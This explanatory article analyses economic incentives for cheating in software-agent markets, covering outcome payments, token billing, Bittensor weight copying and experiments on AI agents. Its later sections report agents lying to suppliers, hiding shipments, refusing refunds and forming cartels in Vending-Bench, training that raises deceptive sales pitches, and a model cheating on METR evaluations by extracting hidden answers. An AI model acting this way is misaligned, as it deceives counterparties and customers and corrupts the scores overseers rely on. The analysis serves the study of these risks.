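# Economic incentives for cheating in software-agent markets, and how designers and managers can respond

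## What is a software-agent market, and what counts as cheating in it?

A software-agent market is a market in which computer programs, called software agents, buy, sell, bid or report results on behalf of people and firms. Each agent chooses its actions within limits set by the person or firm it acts for. The idea predates the current generation of AI. *Market-aware agents for a multiagent world* (Wellman and Wurman, 1998) used the term "computational market" for any collection of software agents that interact through a price system. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now let agents read offers, negotiate in ordinary prose and describe the work they have done. Agents can also make false statements at each of these steps.

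Cheating in a software-agent market means gaining from a false report or a hidden breach of an agreement, regardless of the agent's intent.

### One deal and four kinds of lie

Suppose a retailer wants to clean a data set of 200,000 customer records full of duplicates, misspelt addresses and empty fields. It uses a purchasing agent to find a contractor on a marketplace where a data-services company has placed its own agent, and the two programs settle the terms. The retailer and the data company are the principals, the parties for whom the agents act. Both programs are surrogate agents because each deals with outsiders in its firm's place. The operator is the company that sets and enforces the marketplace's rules. Suppose also that the retailer would pay up to $1,000 for a clean file and that careful work would cost the data company $600. Each sum is private information, which means that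 one party knows it and the other cannot observe it. The data company's past error rate and the care it takes once work begins are also private information.

Before the deal, either agent can misstate its principal's limit. The purchasing agent might claim that the retailer can spend no more than $700, or the supplier's agent might claim costs of $900. The lie deceives the counterparty and gets the liar's principal a larger share of the $400 that the deal creates. If both agents lie, the deal can fail and the $400 is lost, because no price meets both claimed limits.

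Keeping quiet about a limit is a different matter, and often prudent. Varian (1995), in *Economic Mechanism Design for Computerized Agents*, pointed out that a seller who learns the buyer's maximum can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer and keep the whole surplus. An agent can also reveal its limit without stating it. If a selling agent accepts any offer above its principal's lowest acceptable price, a buyer can find that price by starting at zero and raising the bid a little at a time. Where an auction sets the price, a bid that is not the commitment it appears to be misleads the operator too. Varian's example is the Australian government's 1993 auction of satellite-television licences. Ucom won a licence with a bid of A$212 million and defaulted. Ucom had also made the next-highest bid, and after several more defaults it paid A$117 million.

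The supplier's agent can lie about quality in its offer. For example, it might advertise an error rate of 1 per cent when the company's past jobs averaged 8 per cent. This is a fabrication, an advertised claim that the product's true record does not support. The supplier deceives the retailer and gains a contract, or a price, that it would not have got on its true record. Honest suppliers also lose business, even though nobody lied to them.

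After doing the work, the supplier's agent reports that it checked every record when it checked only a tenth of them. The retailer may find out when parcels start coming back, or never. A good or service whose quality or necessity the buyer cannot judge even after buying it is called a credence good. If the operator holds the retailer's money until the supplier reports completion, the agent deceives the operator too. The supplier gains in both cases. An agent can also misreport to its own principal. For example, the purchasing agent might tell the retailer that it inspected the finished file when it did not. The supplier then gains because its bad work is accepted. The vendor that provides the purchasing agent may also gain if its contract includes an outcome payment, which is pay that depends on a reported or measured result, such as a completed purchase.

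Participants can lie about their identity at any stage. For example, a data company might open six accounts that bid against or praise one another as if they belonged to six firms. These false identities are also called Sybil identities. The company gains by deceiving first the operator, whose rules treat the accounts as independent, and then any buyer who relies on the ratings or the apparent competition. Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, noted that a seller can use fake bidders to raise its profit even in a Vickrey auction, a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. They also expected trusted identities to become a commodity, since a software agent would probably prove its identity with a digital signature or something else that others can copy.

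Rules are incentive compatible when an honest report is each participant's best strategy. Varian expresses this as an inequality. Let t be what a participant privately knows, x(r) the outcome that the rules produce when the participant reports r, and u the value of that outcome to the participant. The rules must then satisfy

u(t, x(t)) ≥ u(t, x(r)) for every possible report r,

whatever the others report. A marketplace that simply pays suppliers what they claim as their cost fails the test. The supplier with true costs of $600 earns nothing from an honest report, and $300 from a claim of $900 that the retailer accepts. The inequality concerns facts that a participant already knows when it reports. Work still to come raises a separate problem, and economists have long had separate names for the two.

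### Hidden quality and hidden effort

Adverse selection arises when one side knows something before the deal that the other doesn't. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, illustrated it with used cars. Suppose quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer. Every sale would benefit both sides, but only the owner knows x. At a price p, owners offer only the cars worth less than p to them, so the average car on offer has quality p/2. That car is worth 0.75p to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same happens at any price, so nobody trades. The market fails even if nobody lies, because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad. Similarly, if purchasing agents cannot tell careful data cleaners from careless ones, they will offer a price that fits average work, and the careful firms, whose costs are higher, will leave. Akerlof therefore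 counted both the cheated purchaser's loss and the legitimate business that disappears as costs of dishonesty.

Moral hazard concerns what one side does after the deal, when the other cannot watch. Akerlof distinguished it from adverse selection in a footnote, noting that Kenneth Arrow's 1963 article on medical care had emphasised moral hazard rather than adverse selection. Suppose the supplier has an excellent record, described it truthfully and won the job at $800. Careful work costs $600, leaving a profit of $200, while a quick pass through the file costs $100 and leaves $700. If the retailer pays the same either way, the quick pass earns $500 more, and screening suppliers beforehand doesn't change that. The retailer has to watch the work, check the result or make payment depend on the result. Outcome payments help if the retailer can measure the outcome itself, but if the only measure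 is the supplier's own report, the supplier can skimp on the work and then misreport the outcome.

### Incentives without intent

The arithmetic above doesn't depend on an agent having a mind that decides to deceive, even though words such as "lie" suggest one. Selection, training and instructions can each favour whatever behaviour earns more.

Selection is the simplest case. Firms keep the agents that bring in money and replace the others. If unsupported claims about error rates win contracts, agents that make such claims will spread, even if nobody at any firm has noticed why they do well. Mark Miller and Eric Drexler anticipated this in *Markets and Computation* (1988), where they imagined programs that choose which other programs to employ and expected competition to eliminate those that chose badly. In *Comparative Ecology*, published the same year, they treated both markets and biological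 ecosystems as evolutionary processes. Evolution in a market favors profitable behavior, so it favors honesty only where the rules make honesty profitable.

Training can have the same effect inside a single model. A developer who rewards a model for closed sales strengthens whatever wording came before the sale, including false claims that nobody checked. Instructions work more directly, as when a sales manager tells the agent to win the contract at all costs and does not mention accuracy. Rasmusson and Janson thought that self-interest would enter open markets through ordinary choices like these. People will build agents to serve themselves, or choose ready-made agents that serve their interests over those that serve someone else at the user's expense.

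A false report may also be a plain error. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists hallucination, language models' tendency to invent facts, among the known flaws of existing agents. Whether the falsehood is deliberate matters little to the retailer with a dirty file. It also makes little difference to selection, since a supplier has little reason to correct an error that makes it money.

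Experiments are needed to show how closely real agents follow their incentives. Critics had faulted game theory for a "hyper-rational" view of human beings, but Varian suggested that this view might suit software agents better because they can compute more. He was guessing about programs written to calculate, whereas language models learn from human text. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents trained to mimic human decisions may also pick up human biases.

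### How the idea developed

Computer scientists have viewed parts of distributed systems as economic agents since at least the late 1970s, according to Rasmusson and Janson. At first they used markets only to allocate resources within a system that somebody had designed as a whole. In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler proposed a more ambitious system, which they called "agoric", after the Greek word for a marketplace. Storage and processor time would have owners, who would charge programs for their use. Programs would pass these costs on to whomever they served, and might add a royalty. Miller and Drexler saw one advantage over human markets. A legal system can only penalise those who break a rule, whereas a computer system can make some breaches impossible, for example by preventing one program from reading or altering the contents of another. This prevents theft and tampering,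 but it does not stop a program from promising good service and delivering bad. For that problem, Miller and Drexler proposed reputations and cash bonds, which are already used in human commerce.

Gilad Zlotkin and Jeffrey Rosenschein focused on lying by agents that belong to different owners and bargain over who does which task. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) showed that an agent can profit by lying in some of these negotiations. In their best-known setting, postmen can exchange letters before they set out, to reduce their walking.

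Two postmen work from a post office on an eight-mile loop of streets. The first has one letter for a house a mile to the left of the post office and another for a house three miles to the right. The second has one letter for a house on the far side of the loop, four miles away. Alone, each would walk eight miles. If both declare all their letters, they toss a coin and the loser delivers all three by walking the loop, so each expects to walk four miles. But if the first postman hides the letter for the near house, his declared round is only six miles. He therefore cannot reasonably accept the eight-mile loop, and the second postman delivers both declared letters. The first delivers the hidden letter himself and walks two miles.

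The lie no longer helps if the postmen instead bargain over the odds that one of them carries everything, with the odds set so that each saves the same expected distance on the declared letters. The liar now has a 3/8 chance of walking the whole loop, and otherwise walks two miles with the hidden letter. His expected distance is 3/8 × 8 + 5/8 × 2 = 4.25 miles, longer than the four miles he could have walked by telling the truth. But *The case of the lying postman* reports that hiding letters can still help the liar in some negotiations over odds, while inventing letters never does if the streets branch like a tree, with no loops. Whether a lie helps therefore depends on fine details of the rules and the task.

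Varian's 1995 paper brought mechanism design, the economists' version of this lesson, to an audience interested in electronic commerce. Its central result is the revelation principle. Suppose that under some set of rules, every participant has a best message to send, whatever the others do. That message can depend only on the participant's private information, so a designer can write new rules that ask for this information directly and compute the message from it. Telling the truth is then each participant's best choice. The designer therefore loses nothing by considering only rules that reward honest reports.

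Four years later Rasmusson and Janson reviewed the field and were less optimistic. In most of the agent economies they surveyed, the agents had no real self-interest and followed a given strategy towards a common goal. Researchers had also borrowed incentive-compatible auctions without checking the assumptions behind them. The Vickrey auction works as designed only if bidders cannot communicate on the side and know nothing of each other's bids, and both conditions are hard to guarantee when auctions repeat or run over the internet.

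### Agent markets in late 2026

The longest-running example is high-frequency trading in finance, where algorithms buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, often trading with each other. Tomašev and colleagues treat it as a warning, because interactions among automated traders are suspected of causing the "flash crash" of 2010. They classify agent economies by whether they arose deliberately or accidentally, and by their permeability, meaning how easily trouble inside them spreads to the ordinary economy. They think present trends lead to an agent economy that is both accidental and highly permeable.

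Shopping by consumers' agents is newer, and people still control most of the process. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay for purchases, for a limited group of subscribers in the United States. Medianews' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) explains that the user confirms the items, the sum and the card before every transaction, and that neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card number. Google began to roll out purchases in its AI search and its Gemini app in Canada on 4 November. On 21 October Walmart announced separate profiles for customers' agents, with spending limits such as $50, $100 or $200, and said that it would block agents that break its rules. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) describes those limits as already in use and reports that Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its shop. It also cites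 a survey by the identity company Okta, in which only 31 per cent of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review.

Payment networks have also started to act as operators. According to *The road to agentic commerce* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Mastercard requires agents to register and pass verification before they may transact on its network. The rule addresses the question of who is behind an agent.

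Business purchasing comes closest to the retailer's case. *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026) reported on 19 November that companies can give agents a budget and rules for choosing software on Amazon's cloud marketplace. The agent acts for the buyer, as in the consumer services. In the retailer's deal, the supplier also has an agent negotiating for it.

Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* distinguishes three kinds of market: one-sided markets, closed platforms whose owner controls how agents interact, and open markets where the agents of customers and businesses transact freely. Microsoft simulated a market with agents on both sides, using 100 customers, 300 businesses and entirely synthetic data. Researchers can stage deception freely in the simulation because no real customer loses money when an agent falls for a false claim. However, the simulated businesses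 are not bound by contracts or courts, so the results may not carry over to markets where businesses are.

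## Why can paying agents for outcomes make lying profitable?

When a buyer pays for an outcome but has only the supplier's report of it, lying can be profitable for the supplier. Whether it is depends on the fee, the chance that the buyer finds out, and what the supplier would then lose.

### The condition for a profitable lie

Let b be the fee for each reported success. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the buyer finds out a given false report, and let L be the penalty for each one found, on top of the lost fee. A supplier that reports a success that never happened gains b with probability 1 − d and loses L with probability d. The lie pays when

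(1 − d)b > dL,

so honesty is the better strategy only if

L > b(1 − d)/d.

Suppose a firm pays a vendor $1 for each customer-support case that the vendor's software agent resolves. The agent handles 1,000 cases and solves 600, so an honest report earns $600. If the vendor instead claims all 1,000, and the firm detects 5 per cent of the 400 false claims and only withholds the fee on those, the firm withholds $20 and the vendor earns $980. The vendor has no financial reason to stop, because a detected false claim earns it nothing, the same as honestly reporting that the case was unsolved.

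To deter lying at this detection rate, the penalty must exceed $19 per caught lie. Of the 400 false claims, 380 go undetected and bring in $380 in fees, which 20 penalties of $19 would cancel out. If the firm detects one false claim in five, 320 go undetected and 80 are caught, so any penalty above $4 is enough.

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) made the general argument by modelling offenders as people who weigh their gains against the probability and severity of punishment. The condition for honesty can also be written as d(b + L) > b, where d is the probability of detection, b is the gain from lying, and b + L is the total loss on being caught. A vendor that cares only about its expected earnings therefore responds as strongly to a doubling of the detection probability as to a doubling of the total loss. Because checking takes staff time and a fine costs little to impose, the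 cheapest scheme in theory combines rare checks with very large penalties.

Such penalties can be hard to collect and can fall on honest vendors. A vendor with few assets cannot pay a huge fine, and one that trades under a false identity can abandon that identity, which is one reason to demand a deposit in advance. If the firm wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the 600 true claims, an honest vendor loses a $1 fee and pays a $19 penalty on each of six claims. That costs it 6 × $20 = $120, a fifth of its revenue.

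The firm can also threaten to end the contract, but the vendor can lose the contract only once, so the threat can deter a single lie and still leave lying on a large scale profitable. Suppose the future business is worth $200 in profit to the vendor, and the firm leaves at the first lie it catches but still pays the claims it did not catch. A single false claim has an expected gain of $0.95 and an expected cost of $10, so the vendor expects to lose money on it. Making all 400 false claims almost certainly ends the contract, but it brings in about $380, which is more than the $200 the vendor loses.

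### The trade-off between effort and honesty

A flat fee removes the gain from lying about results, because the payment no longer depends on the reported number, but it also removes the reward for effort. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates this with a gold mine. Hard work costs the miner $10 and raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one-third to two-thirds. Without a find, the mine yields $500. On a flat wage the miner has no reason to work hard, so the owner can expect $1,000 before paying the wage.

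A bonus for finding gold leads the miner to choose hard work. Hard work adds a one-third chance of earning the bonus, so a $30 bonus covers the $10 cost of working hard. The owner's expected return rises to $1,500, minus an average of $20 in bonuses.

This works because the owner sees the gold. Suppose instead that she has only the miner's word, detects 5 per cent of false reports and merely withholds the bonus on those. The miner now collects $30 after a real find and $28.50 on average after a false claim. Hard work gives him an extra one-third chance of gaining the $1.50 difference, which is worth 50 cents. That is too little to justify the effort, so he shirks and reports gold every time. To make hard work worthwhile through the bonus alone, the owner would have to offer $600. Her expected profit would then be $910, less than she would make by paying no bonus and accepting low effort.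 Alternatively, she could keep the bonus at $30 and also charge the miner a penalty of just over $570 for each lie she catches. Weak checking therefore leads the owner to pay undeserved bonuses and removes most of the miner's incentive to work hard.

Pay can distort work even when every report is true. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied jobs that combine several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A worker has limited attention, so stronger pay for a measured task draws attention away from the others. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured tasks matter enough, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus, even if the bonus would work well for the measured task alone. Similarly, a support agent that earns its vendor a fee per resolution brings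 in the most by closing easy cases quickly and putting little effort into difficult ones, and a penalty for false reports does not prevent this.

### Clicks and referrals

Online advertisers have paid for reported outcomes for decades, and criminal courts have dealt with large frauds against them. One scheme, Methbot, exploited payment per view. Its organiser, Aleksandr Zhukov, rented about 2,000 servers in data centres and programmed them to imitate human visitors and load advertisements on counterfeit websites. According to US prosecutors, advertisers paid more than $7 million for advertisements that no human saw. A New York jury convicted Zhukov in 2021, and the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

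Referral fees can also make it profitable to lie about who referred a customer. A shop pays an affiliate, typically the owner of another website, a commission when a visitor follows the affiliate's link and later buys something. A cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser, records the click. Two of eBay's largest affiliates, Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, placed eBay's cookies in the browsers of people who had never clicked on an eBay link, and collected a commission whenever those people shopped at eBay. eBay paid them more than $20 million, and both pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

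The sales in the eBay case were real, but the affiliates lied about what caused them. Checking that each customer had paid would not have exposed the lie. eBay needed to know what the customers would have done without the affiliates, and sales records don't contain that information.

Even when nobody lies, an advertiser can also pay for sales it would have made anyway. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reported an experiment in which eBay stopped buying advertisements on searches for its own name, and ordinary search results brought in 99.5 per cent of the lost clicks. A shopping agent that earns a commission on each sale raises both problems. It can claim credit for a purchase the customer had already decided on, and the shop may struggle to tell this apart from a useful recommendation.

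### Copied scores in open networks

Bittensor is an open network that pays its own token, TAO, to anyone who contributes useful AI work. Miners perform tasks such as answering prompts, and validators test and score their work. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) describes how the network turns these scores into payments. The network combines the scores into a consensus, giving more weight to validators with more TAO at stake, and pays validators more if their scores are close to that consensus. At the time of the study, miners and validators each received 41 per cent of new tokens, and the creators of the network's separate markets, known as subnets, received the remaining 18 per cent.

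The network thus pays validators for agreement, although their job is to test. Suppose testing costs a validator $40 a day and scores close to the consensus earn $100. A validator that tests keeps $60, while one that copies the published scores keeps nearly $100. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, updated in August 2026, reports that some validators do copy the public scores, and that well-tuned copiers can earn more per token staked than honest validators. A copier can aim directly at the consensus, while an honest validator's own measurements will scatter around it. Even if the copied score is accurate, the copier is cheating by collecting payment for a test it never ran. If every validator copied, the scores would contain no new information about the miners.

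Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes the network's remedy, which hides each validator's scores until they are out of date. A validator who copies them then submits scores that no longer match the current consensus, and earns less. This works only if miners' relative performance changes during the delay. If the same miners stay on top for months, old scores remain good enough to copy. TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying* quotes TrustedStake, which stakes TAO for clients, as saying that the difference in returns between copiers and other validators is now negligible. The company has a commercial interest in that claim.

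Collusion is a separate danger, and the evidence for it is weaker. *BitTensor* (2020), the network's founding paper, warned that participants could score one another highly and collect tokens without adding value. The basic payment rule would reward them because the network cannot distinguish deserved scores from undeserved ones. The proposed remedy makes rewards rise steeply as a participant gains the trust of more of the network's stake. This protects honest participants only while they hold most of the stake.

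Lui and Sun examined records from 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025. In more than half, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets could together control 51 per cent of the stake. Validators' rewards closely followed their stake, with correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95. Miners' rewards were only weakly correlated with their performance, at 0.10 to 0.30, although the study measured performance by a trust score that came from validators. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company, and their data end just before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. They found that small groups had the means to collude, but did not report that any had.

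### Bills counted in tokens

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a chunk of text such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The provider generates the tokens and reports how many there were. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains why this rewards providers for overstating the count. The same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, the provider can bill for four without changing the text, and the customer cannot tell.

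Competition can strengthen the temptation to lie. A dishonest provider could advertise half its rival's price per token and report twice as many tokens. It would earn as much per answer as its rival, and its lower advertised price would attract more customers.

Artola Velasco and colleagues also tested whether a provider could still overcharge if it had to disclose how probable each token was, so that customers could challenge an implausible count. Finding the most profitable plausible count is computationally intractable in general, but a simple shortcut was enough to make cheating profitable. Using a small Llama model and 600 prompts, the researchers could overcharge by up to 11.2 per cent when the model was free to choose among many possible tokens. Tighter limits on that choice reduced this to 1.8 or 0.28 per cent. The researchers played the dishonest provider themselves, so the experiment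 shows that such overcharging is possible but is not evidence that any company does it.

The proposed solution is to charge by the character. If the price of a text depended on how it was divided into tokens, the provider would report the more expensive division. To remove this incentive to lie, the price must depend only on the text. If the price is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, it must therefore also be the sum of the prices of individual characters. To keep its average profit margin, a provider could set its price per character to its old price per token multiplied by the average number of tokens per character. Its margin on individual answers would still vary.

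Buyers who keep paying by the token need a better chance of detecting false counts. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a test for a trusted auditor who knows the model's token probabilities. For each answer, the auditor compares the reported count with the average count the model would produce for the same text. A running score starts at 1 and tends to rise when the reported counts are too high. The auditor flags the provider if the score passes 20. An honest provider has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever being flagged. In experiments, the test caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers, a tiny sample for a service with thousands of customers. However, the owner of a proprietary model may refuse to share the probabilities.

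Neither remedy stops a provider from making its answers longer. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such padding in 15 live services that advertised OpenAI models. They sent each question twice, once with an addition designed to lengthen the answer. The addition should have little effect if a provider already pads its answers, and seven services showed this pattern. In laboratory tests on four openly available models, the method wrongly flagged honest services less than 2 per cent of the time on average.

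That error rate may not carry over to the live services. All seven flagged services sold models from the GPT-5 series, while the four that sold the older GPT-4o mini all passed. Newer models may react less to the addition. But a difference between models cannot explain why four of the five services selling GPT-5.4 mini failed and one passed. Chen and colleagues do not regard the results as conclusive evidence of deliberate padding.

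Billing records provide more direct evidence of overcharging. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten gateways, services that resell access to several companies' models. For GPT-4o, eight gateways charged the amount implied by their published prices and reported token counts, and the other two charged 7.6 and 62.8 per cent more. A bill that matches the gateway's own token count can still be too high if that count is false. One of the eight reported about 365,000 output tokens for a set of test questions on which the official service used about 201,000. A false count could explain the difference, but so could longer answers or a different model.

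A seller paid per token can also profit by secretly substituting a cheaper model for the one the customer ordered. Lin and colleagues used a classifier that attributed 13 per cent of one gateway's supposed GPT-5 answers to GPT-5, compared with 97 per cent on the official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to models that are expensive or unavailable in some countries. It identifies 17 of these services in 187 academic papers and tests three in depth. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with the known patterns of the model advertised. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

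Fingerprints give probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim to have established intent. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation, and notes that a gateway may switch models for only part of a customer's traffic. The customer overpays whatever the cause, but a contract that penalises only deliberate substitution would be hard to enforce with this kind of evidence.

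### Resolved cases, as the vendor defines them

The vendor of a support agent often writes the definition of a resolved case and runs the software that counts them, so a fee per resolved case may be further from paying for what the buyer wants than it seems. Intercom launched its Fin support agent in 2023 at $0.99 per resolution. It counted a case as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. Zendesk, which announced outcome-based pricing in 2024, used a stricter definition. It waited for 72 hours of inactivity and then had a language model assess whether the agent had dealt with the request.

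Suppose that in the earlier example, 250 of the 400 customers with unsolved problems give up without complaining. If the contract counts silence as success, the vendor can truthfully report 850 resolutions and earn $850. The firm then pays about $1.42 for each problem actually solved, instead of $1. The vendor has broken no term of the contract, so this is not cheating, and no penalty for lying applies. But the vendor earns as much from a customer who gives up as from one who gets help. If it trains its agent to increase the number of reported resolutions, the agent may learn to make reaching a human tedious.

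These definitions create an incentive, but they are not evidence that Intercom, Zendesk or any other vendor has exploited it. A buyer can reduce the incentive by reclaiming the fee when a customer returns with the same problem, but customers who leave for good never trigger the refund.

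## Do AI agents cheat when the market rewards it?

Some AI agents cheat when the market rewards it, even when told to be truthful, although the most profitable agent in one well-known test never lied. The experiments cover three things that can lead agents to cheat: training on market success, competitive pressure while an already trained model is working, and an instruction to maximise profit. The cause matters because a firm can rewrite an instruction in minutes but can rarely retrain a model it rents.

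### Training on sales

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training using two small, openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and real descriptions of electronics sold on Amazon. A model wrote two sales pitches for each product. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on both pitches and chose one.

El and Zou used two training methods. The simpler one fine-tuned the model on the pitches that most customers preferred, together with the reasoning it had written before each pitch. The other also trained the model to predict the customers' comments, which might teach it why a pitch worked. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou then measured how often customers chose the trained model's pitch over the untrained model's for 1,024 new products, and used GPT-4o to flag pitches that misrepresented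 the product description.

| Model and training method | Choices won against the untrained model | Misleading pitches before training | Misleading pitches after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, preferred pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, preferred pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

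A pitch for a watch case shows how a fabrication can arise. The product description did not mention the case's material, and neither did the untrained model's pitch. After the simpler training, the model claimed the case was made with "high-quality materials", and after the fuller training, it claimed the case was soft, flexible silicone.

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from two different versions of Llama. The version whose sales rose 6.3 points made misleading pitches 5.7 per cent more often than before, while the version with the 14 per cent rise in deception gained 5.9 points in sales. Qwen's results fit poorly with the idea of a trade-off between honesty and sales, since its misleading pitches rose by 40 to 57 per cent while its sales hardly changed.

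The absolute changes are small. If each test product had one pitch, Llama went from about 23 misleading pitches to 27 at most, and Qwen from about 9 to 15. Chance could easily produce differences this small. El and Zou averaged three runs of the GPT-4o check, which reduces grading errors but not random variation in the pitches each model wrote.

The effects were larger elsewhere. When Qwen learned to win followers with posts about news stories, the share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent. In campaign statements written to win voters, disinformation rose by 22 to 27 per cent for both models under both methods. But in Llama's news posts, disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent under the fuller training, even though the posts became more popular.

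El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches, one from the untrained Llama and one from the version with the fuller training. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, so the gain in persuasiveness extended beyond simulated customers to real people. The test did not show that false claims caused the preference. Comparing trained models with untrained ones also does not show how much of the rise in false claims came from selecting winners. Fine-tuning a third group of models on randomly chosen pitches would help separate that effect from the effects of fine-tuning in general.

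### Profit and rivalry in a simulated business

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business settings, studies finished models. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) measured whether an agent could stay coherent through a long series of simple tasks. Andon Labs' current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco to run for one year. The agent finds wholesalers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays $2 a day for its location. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, or make an attractive offer and then change the terms, and unhappy customers demand refunds.

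In every run, the agent receives instructions that profit is its primary goal and that only its final bank balance will count. In a variant called the Arena, several rival agents run machines at the same location. They can email and trade with one another, but each has its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published on 24 September, tested new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each model ran the vending business alone six times, and the three competed in four Arena games. All three lied to suppliers.

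In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soft drink, and its supplier had refused to lower the price to $1.00. Opus then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The lie saved Opus 35 cents a can, and a supplier that cannot see its rival's invoices has little chance of catching such a lie. Grok 4.7 used a similar tactic. It asked a wholesaler that charged $2.55 to match $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that the wholesaler's price was $2.45.

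The misconduct went beyond negotiation. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers forgot to charge for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok's notes included a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Opus 5.5 refused refunds to customers, and Grok refused most refunds.

A false price could be a mistake, because models often misremember figures. Andon Labs therefore counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in its available text at the time, or if its written reasoning shows that it invented the number. One email from Opus 5.5 meets this standard. It listed more than ten prices that a previous distributor had supposedly charged, and every one was between 78 and 80 per cent of the real price. Faulty memory would not produce nearly the same discount on every line. El and Zou's check is looser, since the silicone watch case could have been a guess.

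Opus 5.5 and Grok told these lies in solo runs, so agents can lie even without competition from other vending machines. The Arena made other kinds of misconduct possible. Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5, against two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. After abandoning an agreement with Kimi K3, Opus 5 kept quiet about it for a week while both competitors undercut Kimi K3's prices. Opus 5 also offered rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices.

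How much the profit instruction contributes is harder to establish. A direct test would run the same model in the same business with and without an added requirement to be honest. Comparing different models under the present instructions shows only that the profit instruction does not make every agent lie. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra never lied, according to Andon Labs, and had the highest average balance, $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Opus 5 $11,182, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235.

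Honesty may still cost a particular model money. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models but paid suppliers about twice as much as Opus 4.7, which had deceived them. Some of that difference could be because Opus 4.8 did not use false quotes. But much of its poor performance had other causes. It often left its vending machine nearly empty and sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did.

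### When cheating raises the score

Firms often choose agents by their test scores, and agents can cheat on those tests too. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes in half its attempts.

METR defines cheating on these tasks as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that exposed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

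The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. Counting them as failures, its usual practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several long tasks that provide much of the information. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do.

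Counting a detected cheat as a failure has the same weakness as merely withholding the fee for a false claim. Training a model on such a score would not discourage cheating on tasks it would otherwise fail. The 11.3-hour figure also counts any cheating that METR missed as success.

METR thinks the wording of the task and surrounding prompts can change how often a model cheats, so a rate measured under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to the rate under another. METR also disclosed that a confidentiality agreement required OpenAI to review and approve the post, but says the review did not change its conclusions.

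### Do newer models cheat less?

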